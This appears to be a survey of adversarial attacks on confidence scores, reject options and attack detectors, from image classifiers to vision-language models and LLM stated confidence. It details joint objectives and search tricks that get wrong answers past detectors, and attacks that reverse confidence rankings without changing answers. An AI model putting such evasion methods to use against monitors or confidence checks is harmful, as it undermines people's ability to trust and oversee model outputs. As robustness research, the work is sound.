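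The choice of loss may be a further obstacle. Training can't directly minimise the number of errors and rejections, because that number changes in jumps, so programmers minimise a smooth substitute. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) examines when minimising the substitute also minimises the original number. For linear classifiers that face an attacker and may reject inputs, it proves negative results for convex losses, which are the most common kind and the easiest to minimise. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but it gives a reason to doubt that adding a reject option to a standard loss will be enough.

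Chen and colleagues decide which inputs to reject without training a score. Their method runs ten rounds of PGD on each incoming image against a robustly trained network, within a radius of about 1.4/255 for CIFAR-10, and rejects the image if the network's answer changes. Suppose the original image is 6/255 from the decision boundary, the attacker's budget is 8/255, and the system rejects everything within 2/255 of the boundary. The attacker can cross the boundary by at most 2/255, so every wrong answer within reach falls in the rejected band. Changes smaller than 4/255 leave the image outside the band, so the system still accepts and correctly classifies slightly altered images. This addresses their complaint about the faded target. The method also did better than both the faded target and rectified confidence under their adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. However, the system must run PGD on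 every input before it can answer.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep an ordinary classifier fixed, which preserves its accuracy on benign images, and apply the robust training to a second network, the verifier. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained to recover the true labels of images that fool the classifier into a chosen wrong answer, make the verifier miss the true label, and produce internal activations like those of the wrong class. In use, the score is the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier chose.

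On CIFAR-10, the verifier separated benign images from successful attacks with an AUROC of 0.79 under attacks of up to 8/255 that targeted both the score and the answer. The classifier's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.03 under attacks aimed at confidence. Nearly all of the verifier's performance came from training against such attacks, and without that training its AUROC fell to 0.01. Resemblance to the wrong class didn't help detection, since verifiers trained without that requirement scored 0.83. The verifier is in effect a robustly trained classifier, and it is less accurate on benign images than the fixed classifier (85.7% compared with 93.4%). Its main advantage is that it can reject an answer without supplying a better one.

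## Attacks on the answer and its assessment together

Most of the attacks described so far targeted the classifier alone, and any effect on the correctness score was a side effect. An attacker who knows that the system rejects low-scoring answers has a harder task. The altered image must get a wrong answer, and that answer must also score as trustworthy. Let ŷ(x′) be the network's answer to the altered image x′, y the true class, s the correctness score and t the threshold for accepting an answer. The attacker needs an x′ within the perturbation budget for which

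ŷ(x′) ≠ y and s(x′) ≥ t.

Each condition either holds or doesn't, which gives a gradient search nothing to follow. Attackers therefore use a smooth *joint objective*, of which the simplest is

maximise L(x′, y) + λ s(x′),

where L is the classification loss and λ is the weight on the score. PGD can then run as before, as long as the attacker can also compute the gradient of the score.

For some scores, the second term is hardly necessary. PGD made an ordinary network misclassify the cat photograph with a confidence of 0.9995, even though the attack did not try to raise confidence. The second term matters more when the attack on the answer leaves the score low. If a robustly trained network classifies the attacked photograph as a dog with a confidence of only 0.54, a threshold of 0.6 still rejects the answer.

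A successful joint attack proves that the system can accept a wrong answer on an altered version of that image. A failed attack means either that no such version exists within the budget or that the search missed it. Published tests have often concluded that none existed when the search had missed one.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten recent attack detectors against three kinds of attacker. One doesn't know that the detector exists, another knows its design but not its learned parameters, and the last knows everything. Their basic attack chooses a wrong class k and looks for a small change that produces it:

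minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(largest other logit − z_k, −κ).

The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and fooling the network. The second term falls until class k leads by κ and then stays constant, so the search gains nothing by making the network more confident in the wrong answer beyond that margin.

To include a detector, they treated "attacked" as an extra class. Let d be the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image. The extra class gets the score

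(1 + d) × largest logit.

Suppose dog has the largest logit, 2.6. The extra class scores 3.9 and wins if d is 0.5, but scores 1.3 and loses to dog if d is −0.5. An image that this combined classifier classifies as a dog has therefore fooled both the network and the detector, and the attacker can run the basic attack on the combination.

Several of the ten detectors used only outputs. One of these was the network itself, retrained with an extra class for attacked images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks designed without knowledge of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger than for the undefended network.

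Another detector measured how much the output varies under *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units inside the network. It ran the network 30 times on each image and computed

U = average of (p_1² + … + p_K²) − (p̄_1² + … + p̄_K²),

where p̄_i is the average probability of class i over the runs. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half the runs give cat 0.9 and dog 0.1, and the other half give the reverse, U is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. The detector flagged images with U above a small threshold. Against an attacker unaware of it, it caught 75% of the basic attacks on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10.

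Carlini and Wagner first attacked this detector with the extra-class method, and it still caught 60% of the attacked images. They traced the failure to their objective. U depends on the softmax probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c could balance the terms. They then dropped U from the objective and instead averaged the basic attack's loss over several fixed versions of the network, each with different units switched off. An image that every version classifies as a dog automatically has a low U. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than usual, though they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

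Keeping the parameters secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained another network on separate data and built attacks on it. On digits, these attacks fooled the network protected by dropout 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the two allowed changes 15% larger.

A simpler defence blurred each image before classifying it, which undid 80% of the least confident attacks. But the blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which is the same kind of operation that a convolutional layer performs. Carlini and Wagner therefore treated the blur as an extra first layer and attacked the combined network. The average change to an image needed to fool it did not increase.

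### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017. But Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen of the defences they examined, including the log-odds test and the related detector based on noise and distance to the boundary. They needed no new techniques, because the earlier adaptive tests had failed to break the defences through poor choices of objective or search settings.

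One of the thirteen was a classifier that computed class scores from four terms and rejected images whose scores formed an unusual pattern. Its designers attacked every part of the system at once, and their attack failed even with large changes to the image. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms had much influence on the scores. They attacked that term alone, and avoided rejection by making the image's class scores match those of a benign image from another class. This lowered the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1% at 8/255.

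Another defence had a robustly trained detector for each class. After the classifier chose a class, the system consulted only that class's detector. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to fool the classifier and all the detectors together, which is much harder than fooling the classifier and the one detector consulted. Tramèr and colleagues instead took each wrong class in turn, raised both its probability and its detector's score, and kept the best result. This reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

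A loss is called *consistent* if higher values always mean a stronger attack. The all-detectors loss is not consistent, because an image that fools the one relevant detector may score below an image that partly fools many irrelevant ones. Even a perfect search for the highest loss could therefore miss a successful attack.

One speech-recognition defence compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the beginning of the full transcript, and flagged the recording if they differed. The original tests included an attack very similar to the one that later worked, but it often failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. This was a sign that the attack was faulty, because an attacker with no limit could replace the recording with a genuine recording of another sentence. The main error was that the attack took its target text for the first part from the opening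 letters of the current transcript, which might be wrong at any point in the search, instead of from the attacker's chosen sentence. With this and other corrections, the attack always succeeded. The median change was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended system.

Sometimes an attack fails because its search is too short, even though its objective is right. A defence that combined several deliberately varied networks had 48% accuracy under ten rounds of PGD with very small steps, at a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues improved the search in stages.

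| Change to the attack | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times larger | 26% |
| 250 rounds | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the survivors | 0% |

The several attacks in the original tests were all close variants of PGD with similar settings, so their agreement was weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues also warn against reusing an adaptive attack that defeated an earlier defence, since it is easy to design a fragile defence that blocks one particular attack. They argue that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed for the specific defence.

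### Harder attacks on jointly trained networks

Pang and colleagues tested confidence-calibrated training, which uses a faded target, and rectified confidence against stronger attacks. The *multi-target attack* tries to produce each of the nine wrong classes separately. For each class, it takes 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, or 18,000 steps per image in total. GAMA uses the network's output on the original image to guide the search, and they ran versions based on PGD and the Frank–Wolfe method. The figures are TPR-95 accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

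| Training and score | PGD, 100 rounds | Multi-target | GAMA, PGD | GAMA, Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faded target, confidence | 51.68% | 34.21% | 49.78% | 38.01% |
| Faded target, rectified confidence | 53.89% | 36.48% | 51.30% | 40.72% |
| Adversarial training, rectified confidence | 58.21% | 56.18% | 57.57% | 54.08% |
| TRADES, confidence | 57.62% | 53.69% | 56.89% | 50.88% |
| TRADES, rectified confidence | 58.52% | 54.83% | 57.93% | 51.48% |

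All these attacks target the classifier alone, so the drops in TPR-95 accuracy don't measure resistance to a joint attack. The faded target loses 17 points under the multi-target attack, whereas adversarial training with rectified confidence loses two. Pushing the network towards one chosen wrong class also tends to raise its confidence, which may be why the multi-target attack so badly hurts a network that relies on low confidence under attack. But TPR-95 accuracy depends on both how many answers are wrong and how well the score ranks them. Pang and colleagues don't give the accuracy before rejection for these attacks, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from worse ranking.

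Changing the kind of attack lowered accuracy more than running the same attack for longer. For adversarial training with rectified confidence, extending PGD from 100 to 1,000 rounds lowered TPR-95 accuracy from 58.21% to 57.57%, while the Frank–Wolfe version of GAMA lowered it to 54.08%.

### Five objectives against rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues also attacked the answer and rectified confidence together, using five objectives. Each attack ran for 500 steps from ten starting points, with several values of the weight η on the score.

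| To change the answer | To mislead the score |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | Logarithm of rectified confidence |
| Cross-entropy loss | Training loss of rectified confidence |
| A loss acting directly on confidence | Logarithm of rectified confidence |
| A loss acting directly on confidence | Training loss of rectified confidence |
| The same, for each wrong class in turn | Training loss of rectified confidence |

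They report that their network outperformed the comparison methods under all five objectives. For plain confidence on an adversarially trained network, the TPR-95 accuracy was 56.73% under the first objective in the table and 52.19% under the last.

This is a more serious test than most defences receive, but the objectives have weaknesses of the kind that Tramèr and colleagues describe. Consider cross-entropy combined with the logarithm of rectified confidence. Rectified confidence is c × A, where c is the confidence and A the learned correction. While the network's answer is still right, the probability of the true class is c, so the objective equals

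−log c + η log(c × A) = −(1 − η) log c + η log A.

If η is above 1, this expression grows as the network becomes more confident in the *right* answer, so the search can get stuck at a confident right answer. Kalita and Singh's attack on their consistency score probably had the same problem at its largest weight. If η is very small, the score has little effect on the search.

Maximising the training loss of rectified confidence has a different problem. It doesn't always lead towards a wrong answer that the system would accept, because the loss grows as rectified confidence R moves away from true confidence T in either direction. A wrong answer with T = 0.01 and R = 0.99, which the attacker wants, has a loss of about 4.6. But a right answer with T = 0.9 and R = 0.01, which the system would reject, has a loss of about 4.1. Lowering the scores of right answers can still hurt TPR-95 accuracy,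 because it forces the threshold down and lets more errors through.

Rejection by rectified confidence had also added only about four points of accuracy under ordinary PGD, so a joint attack had little gain to remove. If an attacker made the score useless without causing more wrong answers, accuracy on the accepted answers would fall back to about 54%. The losses under joint attack are therefore small mostly because the classifier is robust, and we can infer little about the score from them.

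Pang and colleagues increased the perturbation budget to check that their attacks were following useful gradients. Accuracy before rejection fell from 54.40% at 8/255 to 33.56% at 16/255 and 0.95% at 128/255. The speech-recognition defence failed this check. Here the check covers only the attack on the classifier, so it doesn't show that the gradients of rectified confidence are equally useful to an attacker.

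### The smallest change that fools both

In another test, Pang and colleagues measured how much an attacker must change an image to get a wrong answer accepted. Their attack was like Carlini and Wagner's, with an added term that raises the correctness score. An attack succeeded if the answer was wrong and its score exceeded the median score on the training set. The figures are averages of the largest change to any colour value, in units of 1/255.

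| Score, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, answer only | CIFAR-10, answer and score | CIFAR-100, answer only | CIFAR-100, answer and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 14.30 | 30.48 | 8.20 | 23.05 |
| Energy | 14.70 | 37.54 | 8.58 | 25.69 |
| Rectified confidence | 14.99 | 38.58 | 8.53 | 28.67 |

Fooling both the classifier and rectified confidence took a change about 2.6 times larger on CIFAR-10 than fooling the classifier alone. Fooling the classifier and the energy score took almost as large a change, so adversarial training explains more of the result than the choice of score does. Rectified confidence had a clearer lead over the energy score on CIFAR-10 when the change was measured as the sum of the squared changes, at 3.28 compared with 2.42.

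The required score makes the attacker's task look harder than it is, because a system that keeps 95% of its correct answers accepts many scores below the median. An attacker could therefore stop much earlier. The average of 38.58 also doesn't show how many images the attacker could defeat within the usual budget of 8. The figures are upper limits on the change an attacker needs, since a search can miss smaller changes.

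### Why 84.32% under AutoAttack is not resistance

Among scores that don't need the true label, rectified confidence has the highest accuracy on accepted answers that Pang and colleagues report under attack, 84.32% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack alters images only to change the answer, not to raise the correctness score. When it fails, it returns the original image, so the correct answers in this test come from unaltered images, where scores tend to be high, and the wrong answers come from attacked ones.

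The network was right on 48.62% of images, or 4,862 out of 10,000. A threshold that keeps 95% of those accepts about 4,619 right answers. If 84.32% of the accepted answers are right, the threshold also accepts about 860 of the 5,138 wrong answers, or 17%. Under ten-round PGD, where the right answers also come from altered images, the same calculation shows that the threshold accepts about 81% of wrong answers.

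An evaluation should fix the threshold for accepting an answer in advance, using benign images, and the attack should search for a wrong answer that passes it. Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack can't be applied directly to defences that detect attacks. AutoAttack also fell short on defences without a detector. Of four defences tested with both AutoAttack and Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks, AutoAttack succeeded only partly on two, which their attacks broke completely.

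### A detector that compares layers

Signals from inside the network might be harder for attackers to imitate than a trustworthy output. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) looked for unusual changes between layers. They found that attacks often cause a sudden large change at a few layers, while harmless alterations such as cropping and mirroring change the layers more evenly.

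Their detector combines two scores and needs only benign images for training. For the first score, small networks reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. Large reconstruction errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. For the second score, the detector runs the classifier on slightly transformed copies of the image and compares the change in the output with the change in the hidden layers. A large change in the output is suspicious if the hidden layers change little.

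Yun and colleagues tested two attackers with full access to the classifier, only one of whom knew about the detector. When the attacker who didn't know about it used PGD, the detector caught 99.27% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with 5% false alarms. The informed attacker ran 50 rounds of PGD to increase the classification loss and lower the combined detection score, with a weight λ on lowering the score. The next table gives *system robust accuracy*, the share of images for which the attack fails to produce an undetected wrong answer. It covers only images that the classifier got right before the attack.

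| Weight on evading detection | 5% false alarms | 25% false alarms | 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | 23.39% | 54.32% | 74.83% |
| λ = 0.5 | 22.64% | 51.19% | 73.00% |
| λ = 1 | 20.72% | 44.48% | 68.53% |

At 5% false alarms, the attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the images. The measure also counts a detected wrong answer as a success for the defence, so the network gives the right answer on fewer images than these figures suggest. The strongest attack in every column used the largest weight tested, and a larger one might do better. The differences at 5% false alarms are within the variation between runs, but those at 25% are clearer.

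*Orthogonal PGD* separates the direction that changes the answer from the one that evades the detector, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a weight. It left 33.70% at the same false-alarm rate. A test that used only this attack would have overstated the detector's robustness.

The two aims conflicted near the images that ordinary PGD produced. Yun and colleagues took 1,000 of these images and compared the direction that would further increase the classification loss with the direction that would lower the layer-reconstruction score. The two were at least partly opposed on 99.8% of the images. The joint attack still succeeded on most images, so a conflict near the result of one attack doesn't rule out other images that satisfy both aims.

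They also tried an attack that uses 1,000 queries and no gradients. The system kept 97.62% robust accuracy, but the attack queried only the classifier's output and did not target the detector. Like the AutoAttack result for rectified confidence, this figure is not evidence of resistance to a joint attack.

With an adversarially trained classifier, system robust accuracy under the informed PGD attack rose to between 93.32% and 93.57% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Other adversarially trained classifiers gave lower figures. One that kept 55.88% accuracy under attack reached 83.08% with the detector, so the detector caught about 62% of the remaining errors. Both results come from the designers' own attacks, and Yun and colleagues say that stronger detector-aware searches, more restarts and other query attacks have yet to be tried.

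### A verifier trained against joint attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier uses internal activations only during training. After that, the detector needs only the outputs of the classifier and the verifier. The attacker knows both networks and chooses a wrong class in advance. In the main tests, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255. For each test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept 1,000 attacked images that had fooled the classifier and measured how many the detector accepted.

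| Score under direct attack | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Classifier's confidence | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Classifier's energy score | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Linear model on internal activations | 98% | 99% | 100% |

Each attack targeted the score in its own row, and each detector used a threshold meant to reject about 5% of benign images. Access to internal activations gave the linear model no advantage. The verifier does much better than the other scores, but it still accepts more than half of the wrong answers. Since the attack nearly always fools the classifier, it can turn about half of the images the classifier first got right into wrong answers that the system accepts.

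Robust networks can do better than this without rejecting any inputs. The top CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard misclassifies about 26% of all test images under AutoAttack at the same budget. The comparison is not a fair test of the methods, because that network had far more training data and computation. But the attack on the verifier had to reach a class chosen beforehand, and an attack that could aim for any wrong class would have more ways to succeed.

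Two attacks not used in the verifier's training gave almost the same results as PGD. One is the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack, and the other starts from AutoAttack's images and refines them with 80 rounds of detector-aware PGD. All three are closely related, so their agreement is weak evidence about other search methods. An attack that limited the overall size of the change to 3.0 passed the detector 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10.

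## Attacks that change the confidence and leave the answer

Some attacks change only the confidence score and keep every answer the same. They leave accuracy unchanged, whereas an attack that gets wrong answers past a correctness predictor also lowers accuracy, which an operator may notice by checking a labelled sample. If the network classifies an image x correctly, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ within the budget that minimizes s(x′) while keeping ŷ(x′) = ŷ(x). If the network misclassifies x, the attacker maximizes s(x′) under the same condition.

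Suppose a network classifies five images, and an attacker changes its confidence in each answer as follows.

| Image | Answer | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Right | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | Right | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Accuracy is 60% both before and after the attack. Before it, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Afterwards, the right answer has the higher confidence in only two of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.33. A system that accepts answers with confidence of at least 0.7 accepts three right answers and no wrong ones before the attack, and one of each afterwards. Only 50% of the answers it accepts are then right, compared with 60% if it accepted all five.

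### One small step

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) described the first attack of this kind in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. They gave the example of a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker could ruin the lender by raising the model's confidence that future defaulters will repay, without changing any of its predictions.

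The attack moves every colour value by the full budget in a single step, in the direction that lowers confidence if the answer is right and raises it if the answer is wrong. If the step changes the answer, the attacker halves it and tries again, up to 15 times. If the answer still changes, the attacker leaves the image unaltered. The attacker needs to know which answers are right, but could use a more accurate model's answers in place of the true labels.

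Galil and El-Yaniv tested five ordinary ImageNet classifiers on 50,000 images and measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. The table gives this average for one of them, EfficientNet-B0, and for an adversarially trained version of it. The attacker has full access to the network, and budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
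|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| 0.00005 | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| 0.0005 | 29.2% | 14.5% |
| 0.005 (about 1.3/255) | 55.3% | 57.0% |

The ordinary network is wrong on 22.3% of images in every row. If confidence ranked its answers at random, the average would also be 22.3%, so a budget of 0.0005 already makes confidence worse than guessing. The worst possible ranking puts every wrong answer first. For a network that is wrong on a share e of its answers, the average is then

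e + e log(1/e),

which is 55.8% for e = 0.223. The largest budget in the table therefore reverses the ranking almost completely, although it is less than a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

Such small changes are enough because the attack doesn't have to push any image across the decision boundary. It does damage as soon as a wrong answer on one image gets higher confidence than a right answer on another. However, the smallest changes would be lost in an ordinary image file, which stores only whole steps on the 0–255 scale. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of a step.

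Attackers without access to the network's weights can make the altered images using other networks. Galil and El-Yaniv used ten separately trained copies of ResNet-50 and a budget of 0.005. Their attack raised the average error rate from 7.0% to 43.7% on another ResNet-50, but only from 6.9% to 18.5% on EfficientNet-B0. The attacker still had to query the target network to check that its answer hadn't changed.

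More elaborate scores also failed under attack. Averaging the probabilities of five ResNet-50 networks helped at an attack budget of 0.0005, where the average error rate was 15.5%, compared with 26.9% for one network. It helped much less at 0.005, where the rates were 52.3% and 55.5%. On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 6.46% without rejection and 0.67% on the answers it accepted. Attacking its accept-or-reject output directly raised the error rate on accepted answers to 7.72%, and attacking the ordinary confidence raised it to 8.29%, so under both attacks the accepted answers were wrong more often than the network's answers overall.

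### Calibration attacks

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) extended the idea to four aims: lower every confidence, raise every confidence, lower it on right answers and raise it on wrong ones, or move each confidence to a random target. The main attack only needs to query the classifier. It adapts Square Attack, keeping a random change to the image when it moves the confidence in the desired direction without changing the answer. The table shows its effect on two CIFAR-100 classifiers, a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy and a vision transformer with 93.5%.

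| Attack | ResNet-50, calibration error | ResNet-50, mean confidence | Transformer, calibration error | Transformer, mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.064 | 0.882 |
| Lower all | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| Raise all | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.043 | 0.974 |
| Lower right, raise wrong | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.616 | 0.431 |
| Random targets | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.549 | 0.471 |

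The transformer was already underconfident, so raising all its confidences improved its calibration. Raising confidence can't harm an accurate network's calibration much, because most of its answers are correct.

The third attack has a theoretical limit. With K classes, confidence in an unchanged answer can't fall below 1/K. If all right answers end at 1/K and all wrong ones at 1, a network with accuracy q has a calibration error of

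q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K,

or 0.99 for the ResNet-50. The attacks stopped well short of this because they ran for a limited number of rounds. The damage was already severe at a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, which is larger than the budgets in most of the work on CIFAR-10.

Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. On the ResNet-50, lowering a confidence of about 0.9 by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it by ten points took 36.5. Part of the difference comes from softmax. With two classes, going from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the logit margin by 0.8, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it by 2.4.

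Attacks that change the confidence but not the answer were harder to detect than ordinary attacks. A detector based on unusual frequencies in the image or the network's activations had an AUROC of 1.00 on the original Square Attack, 0.71 on attacks that lowered confidence and 0.52 on attacks that raised it. A detector based on distances between internal activations did better, with 0.90 on attacks that lowered confidence and 0.78 on attacks that raised it.

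Calibration error doesn't measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The most successful defence in the study moves low confidences into a higher, narrower range, which reduced the ResNet-50's calibration error under the third attack to 0.218. But it keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't repair a ranking that the attack has reversed.

### Whether robust training helps

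Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that adversarial training gives no significant protection, but their figures are a little more favourable. It halved the average error rate at a budget of 0.0005, and the benefit disappeared only at 0.005. They tested just one adversarially trained network, which used AdvProp, a method that uses attacked images mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary ones. Their result is therefore weak evidence about networks trained to withstand attacks of 4/255 or 8/255.

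Obadinma and colleagues tested three networks of that stronger kind from the CIFAR-100 leaderboard of RobustBench. The attack that lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones increased their calibration error from 0.14–0.19 to 0.21–0.25, a much smaller rise than on the ordinary ResNet-50. Obadinma and colleagues still considered these networks unsuitable where calibration matters, because they were poorly calibrated before the attack. The small rise also doesn't prove that confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones as well as before, since a well-calibrated score can rank answers badly.

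Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion from Galil and El-Yaniv. They measured how far PGD could raise and lower the output entropy of 23 networks from RobustBench. At 8/255, the average gap between the highest and lowest entropy was 0.34 to 0.92 on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, out of a possible 2.30. They marked the result for a fifteenth network as unreliable because its design hinders gradient-based attacks. They tested no ordinary network for comparison, so these figures don't show how much of the resistance comes from robust training. The attacks could also change the answer, so an attacker who must preserve it may be able to move the entropy even less.

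They support their conclusion with a two-class argument. Let z > 1/2 be the true probability of the likelier class, and suppose an attack can always take β away from the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Adversarial training then minimises

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β),

where α is the network's probability for the likelier class on the unaltered image. The minimum is at α = z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network reports 0.74. Ledda and colleagues reason that a network which starts with lower confidence is harder to push to high confidence.

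Ranking answers by confidence, however, depends less on the starting level than on the gap between right and wrong answers, and the same formula shrinks that gap. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.74 and 0.56, so the difference falls from 0.30 to 0.18. Although an attacker can't change a robust network's confidence as much, a smaller change is enough to disrupt the ranking.

Another of their experiments measures ranking. They mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from ten unfamiliar classes, then raised the network's confidence on the unfamiliar ones only. Without an attack, entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 on six robust networks. Under an attack of size 8/255, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 on five of them and to 0.35 on the sixth, which appears to be one of the two networks on which the logit margin failed to track fragility. An attacker who also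 lowered confidence on the familiar images would probably lower the AUROC further. Robust training therefore seems to weaken these attacks considerably, but it doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) argues that calibration needs its own defence, with provable bounds.

### Holding a whole generated answer fixed

A vision-language model answers a question about an image by generating text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on four such models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. Each test used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each colour value in the image by up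 to 8/255.

The logit of every token in the original answer had to exceed that of any alternative token by at least a fixed margin. Khanmohammadi and colleagues then saved the altered image with whole-number colour values, generated the answer again and rejected the image if any character differed. They tested seven confidence signals, including the probability of the answer's tokens, probes trained on hidden activations, a measure of stability under internal changes, and combinations of these. The table gives results for GQA, one of the three sets of questions. The first two columns of numbers are medians over the seven signals.

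| AUROC on GQA | No attack | Attacker knows which answers are right | Attacker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.797 | 0.016 | 0.291 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.780 | 0.009 | 0.353 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.828 | 0.007 | 0.327 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.745 | 0.060 | 0.432 |

Across all models, signals and question sets, the informed attack pushed the AUROC below 0.5 in 83 of 84 cases. In the remaining case the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

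The last column covers only two signals, but it shows the more realistic attack. The attacker guesses that high-confidence answers are right and low-confidence answers are wrong, then lowers the high confidences and raises the low ones. Exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.80 would give 0.20, so a more informative signal also helps the attacker choose which confidences to raise and which to lower.

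Khanmohammadi and colleagues also simulated a system that rejects answers scoring below a threshold, set to let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had rejected. When they attacked the system's own score and adjusted for how often each model is normally wrong, accepting every answer was more accurate than using the score in all 12 combinations of model and questions.

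A further test limited how much the whole probability distribution over the next token could change. With a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.2 at each position, one probe still showed 62% of the full effect on average. Khanmohammadi and colleagues take this as evidence that the answer doesn't determine the confidence. This limit is fairly loose because it lets the probability of a token shift by about 0.3. At a limit of 0.05, 36% of the effect remained. An attacker can therefore mislead a probe that reads hidden activations instead of outputs while changing the output only moderately.

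### Defences, and the effect of longer answers

Khanmohammadi and colleagues next trained new probes against the attack, and found that the probes became more robust only by becoming less informative. For Gemma on yes-or-no questions about which objects are in the picture, a lightly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.865 without an attack and 0.061 under attack. The most robust probe had 0.629 without an attack and 0.385 under attack. The two aims conflict. In the extreme case, a score computed only from the question and the answer can't be moved by changing the image, but it also can't measure whether the answer fits the image.

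The models stayed frozen in these experiments. A probe can ignore activations that the attacker controls, but it can't make them more stable. Adversarial training of an image classifier also changes the activations, so the probes' failure doesn't rule out a robust signal in a model retrained end to end.

A separate verifier model, which judges the answer given the image and the question, remained reliable only when the attacker couldn't access it. The figures are averages over 12 pairs, each made up of an answering model and a verifier.

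| Attacker's access to the verifier | Verifier's AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None, attack aimed at the answering model | 0.571 |
| Sees accept or reject | 0.601 |
| Sees the score | 0.480 |
| Full access | 0.287 |

Longer answers were harder to attack. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues prompted for reasoning, three of the models gave answers of roughly 90 tokens, and only about 3% of attack steps left such an answer unchanged. The probability of the answer's tokens still became a misleading signal on all four models. The scores of two standard probes fell from 0.60–0.68 to 0.38–0.43 on Gemma and Molmo, but stayed at 0.58–0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA. The finding that no signal was both informative and robust therefore applies to short answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found nothing that explained why the models differed.

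With generated text, as with fixed-class classifiers, an attacker can reverse the confidence ranking of right and wrong answers without changing any of them, so monitoring accuracy gives no warning. None of these studies retrained a text-generating model to resist the attack, so it is not yet known whether the classifier results on robust training also hold for generated text. The vision-language attack must be computed separately for each image and doesn't transfer between models, and strong JPEG compression removes between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which the attacker can move the score.

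### Confidence that a model states in words

Users of a commercial language model often can't see its probabilities, but they can ask it to state how confident it is. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested how easily small changes to the text lower this stated confidence. Some of their attacks replaced words with synonyms, introduced typing errors, or swapped and removed words. Others added to the general instructions a sequence of words chosen by trial and error to lower confidence on many questions at once. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, both old by current standards, on medical, general-knowledge and multi-step reasoning questions.

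These attacks were allowed to change the answer, and often did. Averaged over all the tests, one synonym attack lowered stated confidence on 29.3% of questions, by 18.5 points where it succeeded. It changed 22.2% of the answers that were originally right and 34.9% of those that were originally wrong. An attack that randomly replaced, swapped and removed words changed 42.0% of the right answers and 74.0% of the wrong ones.

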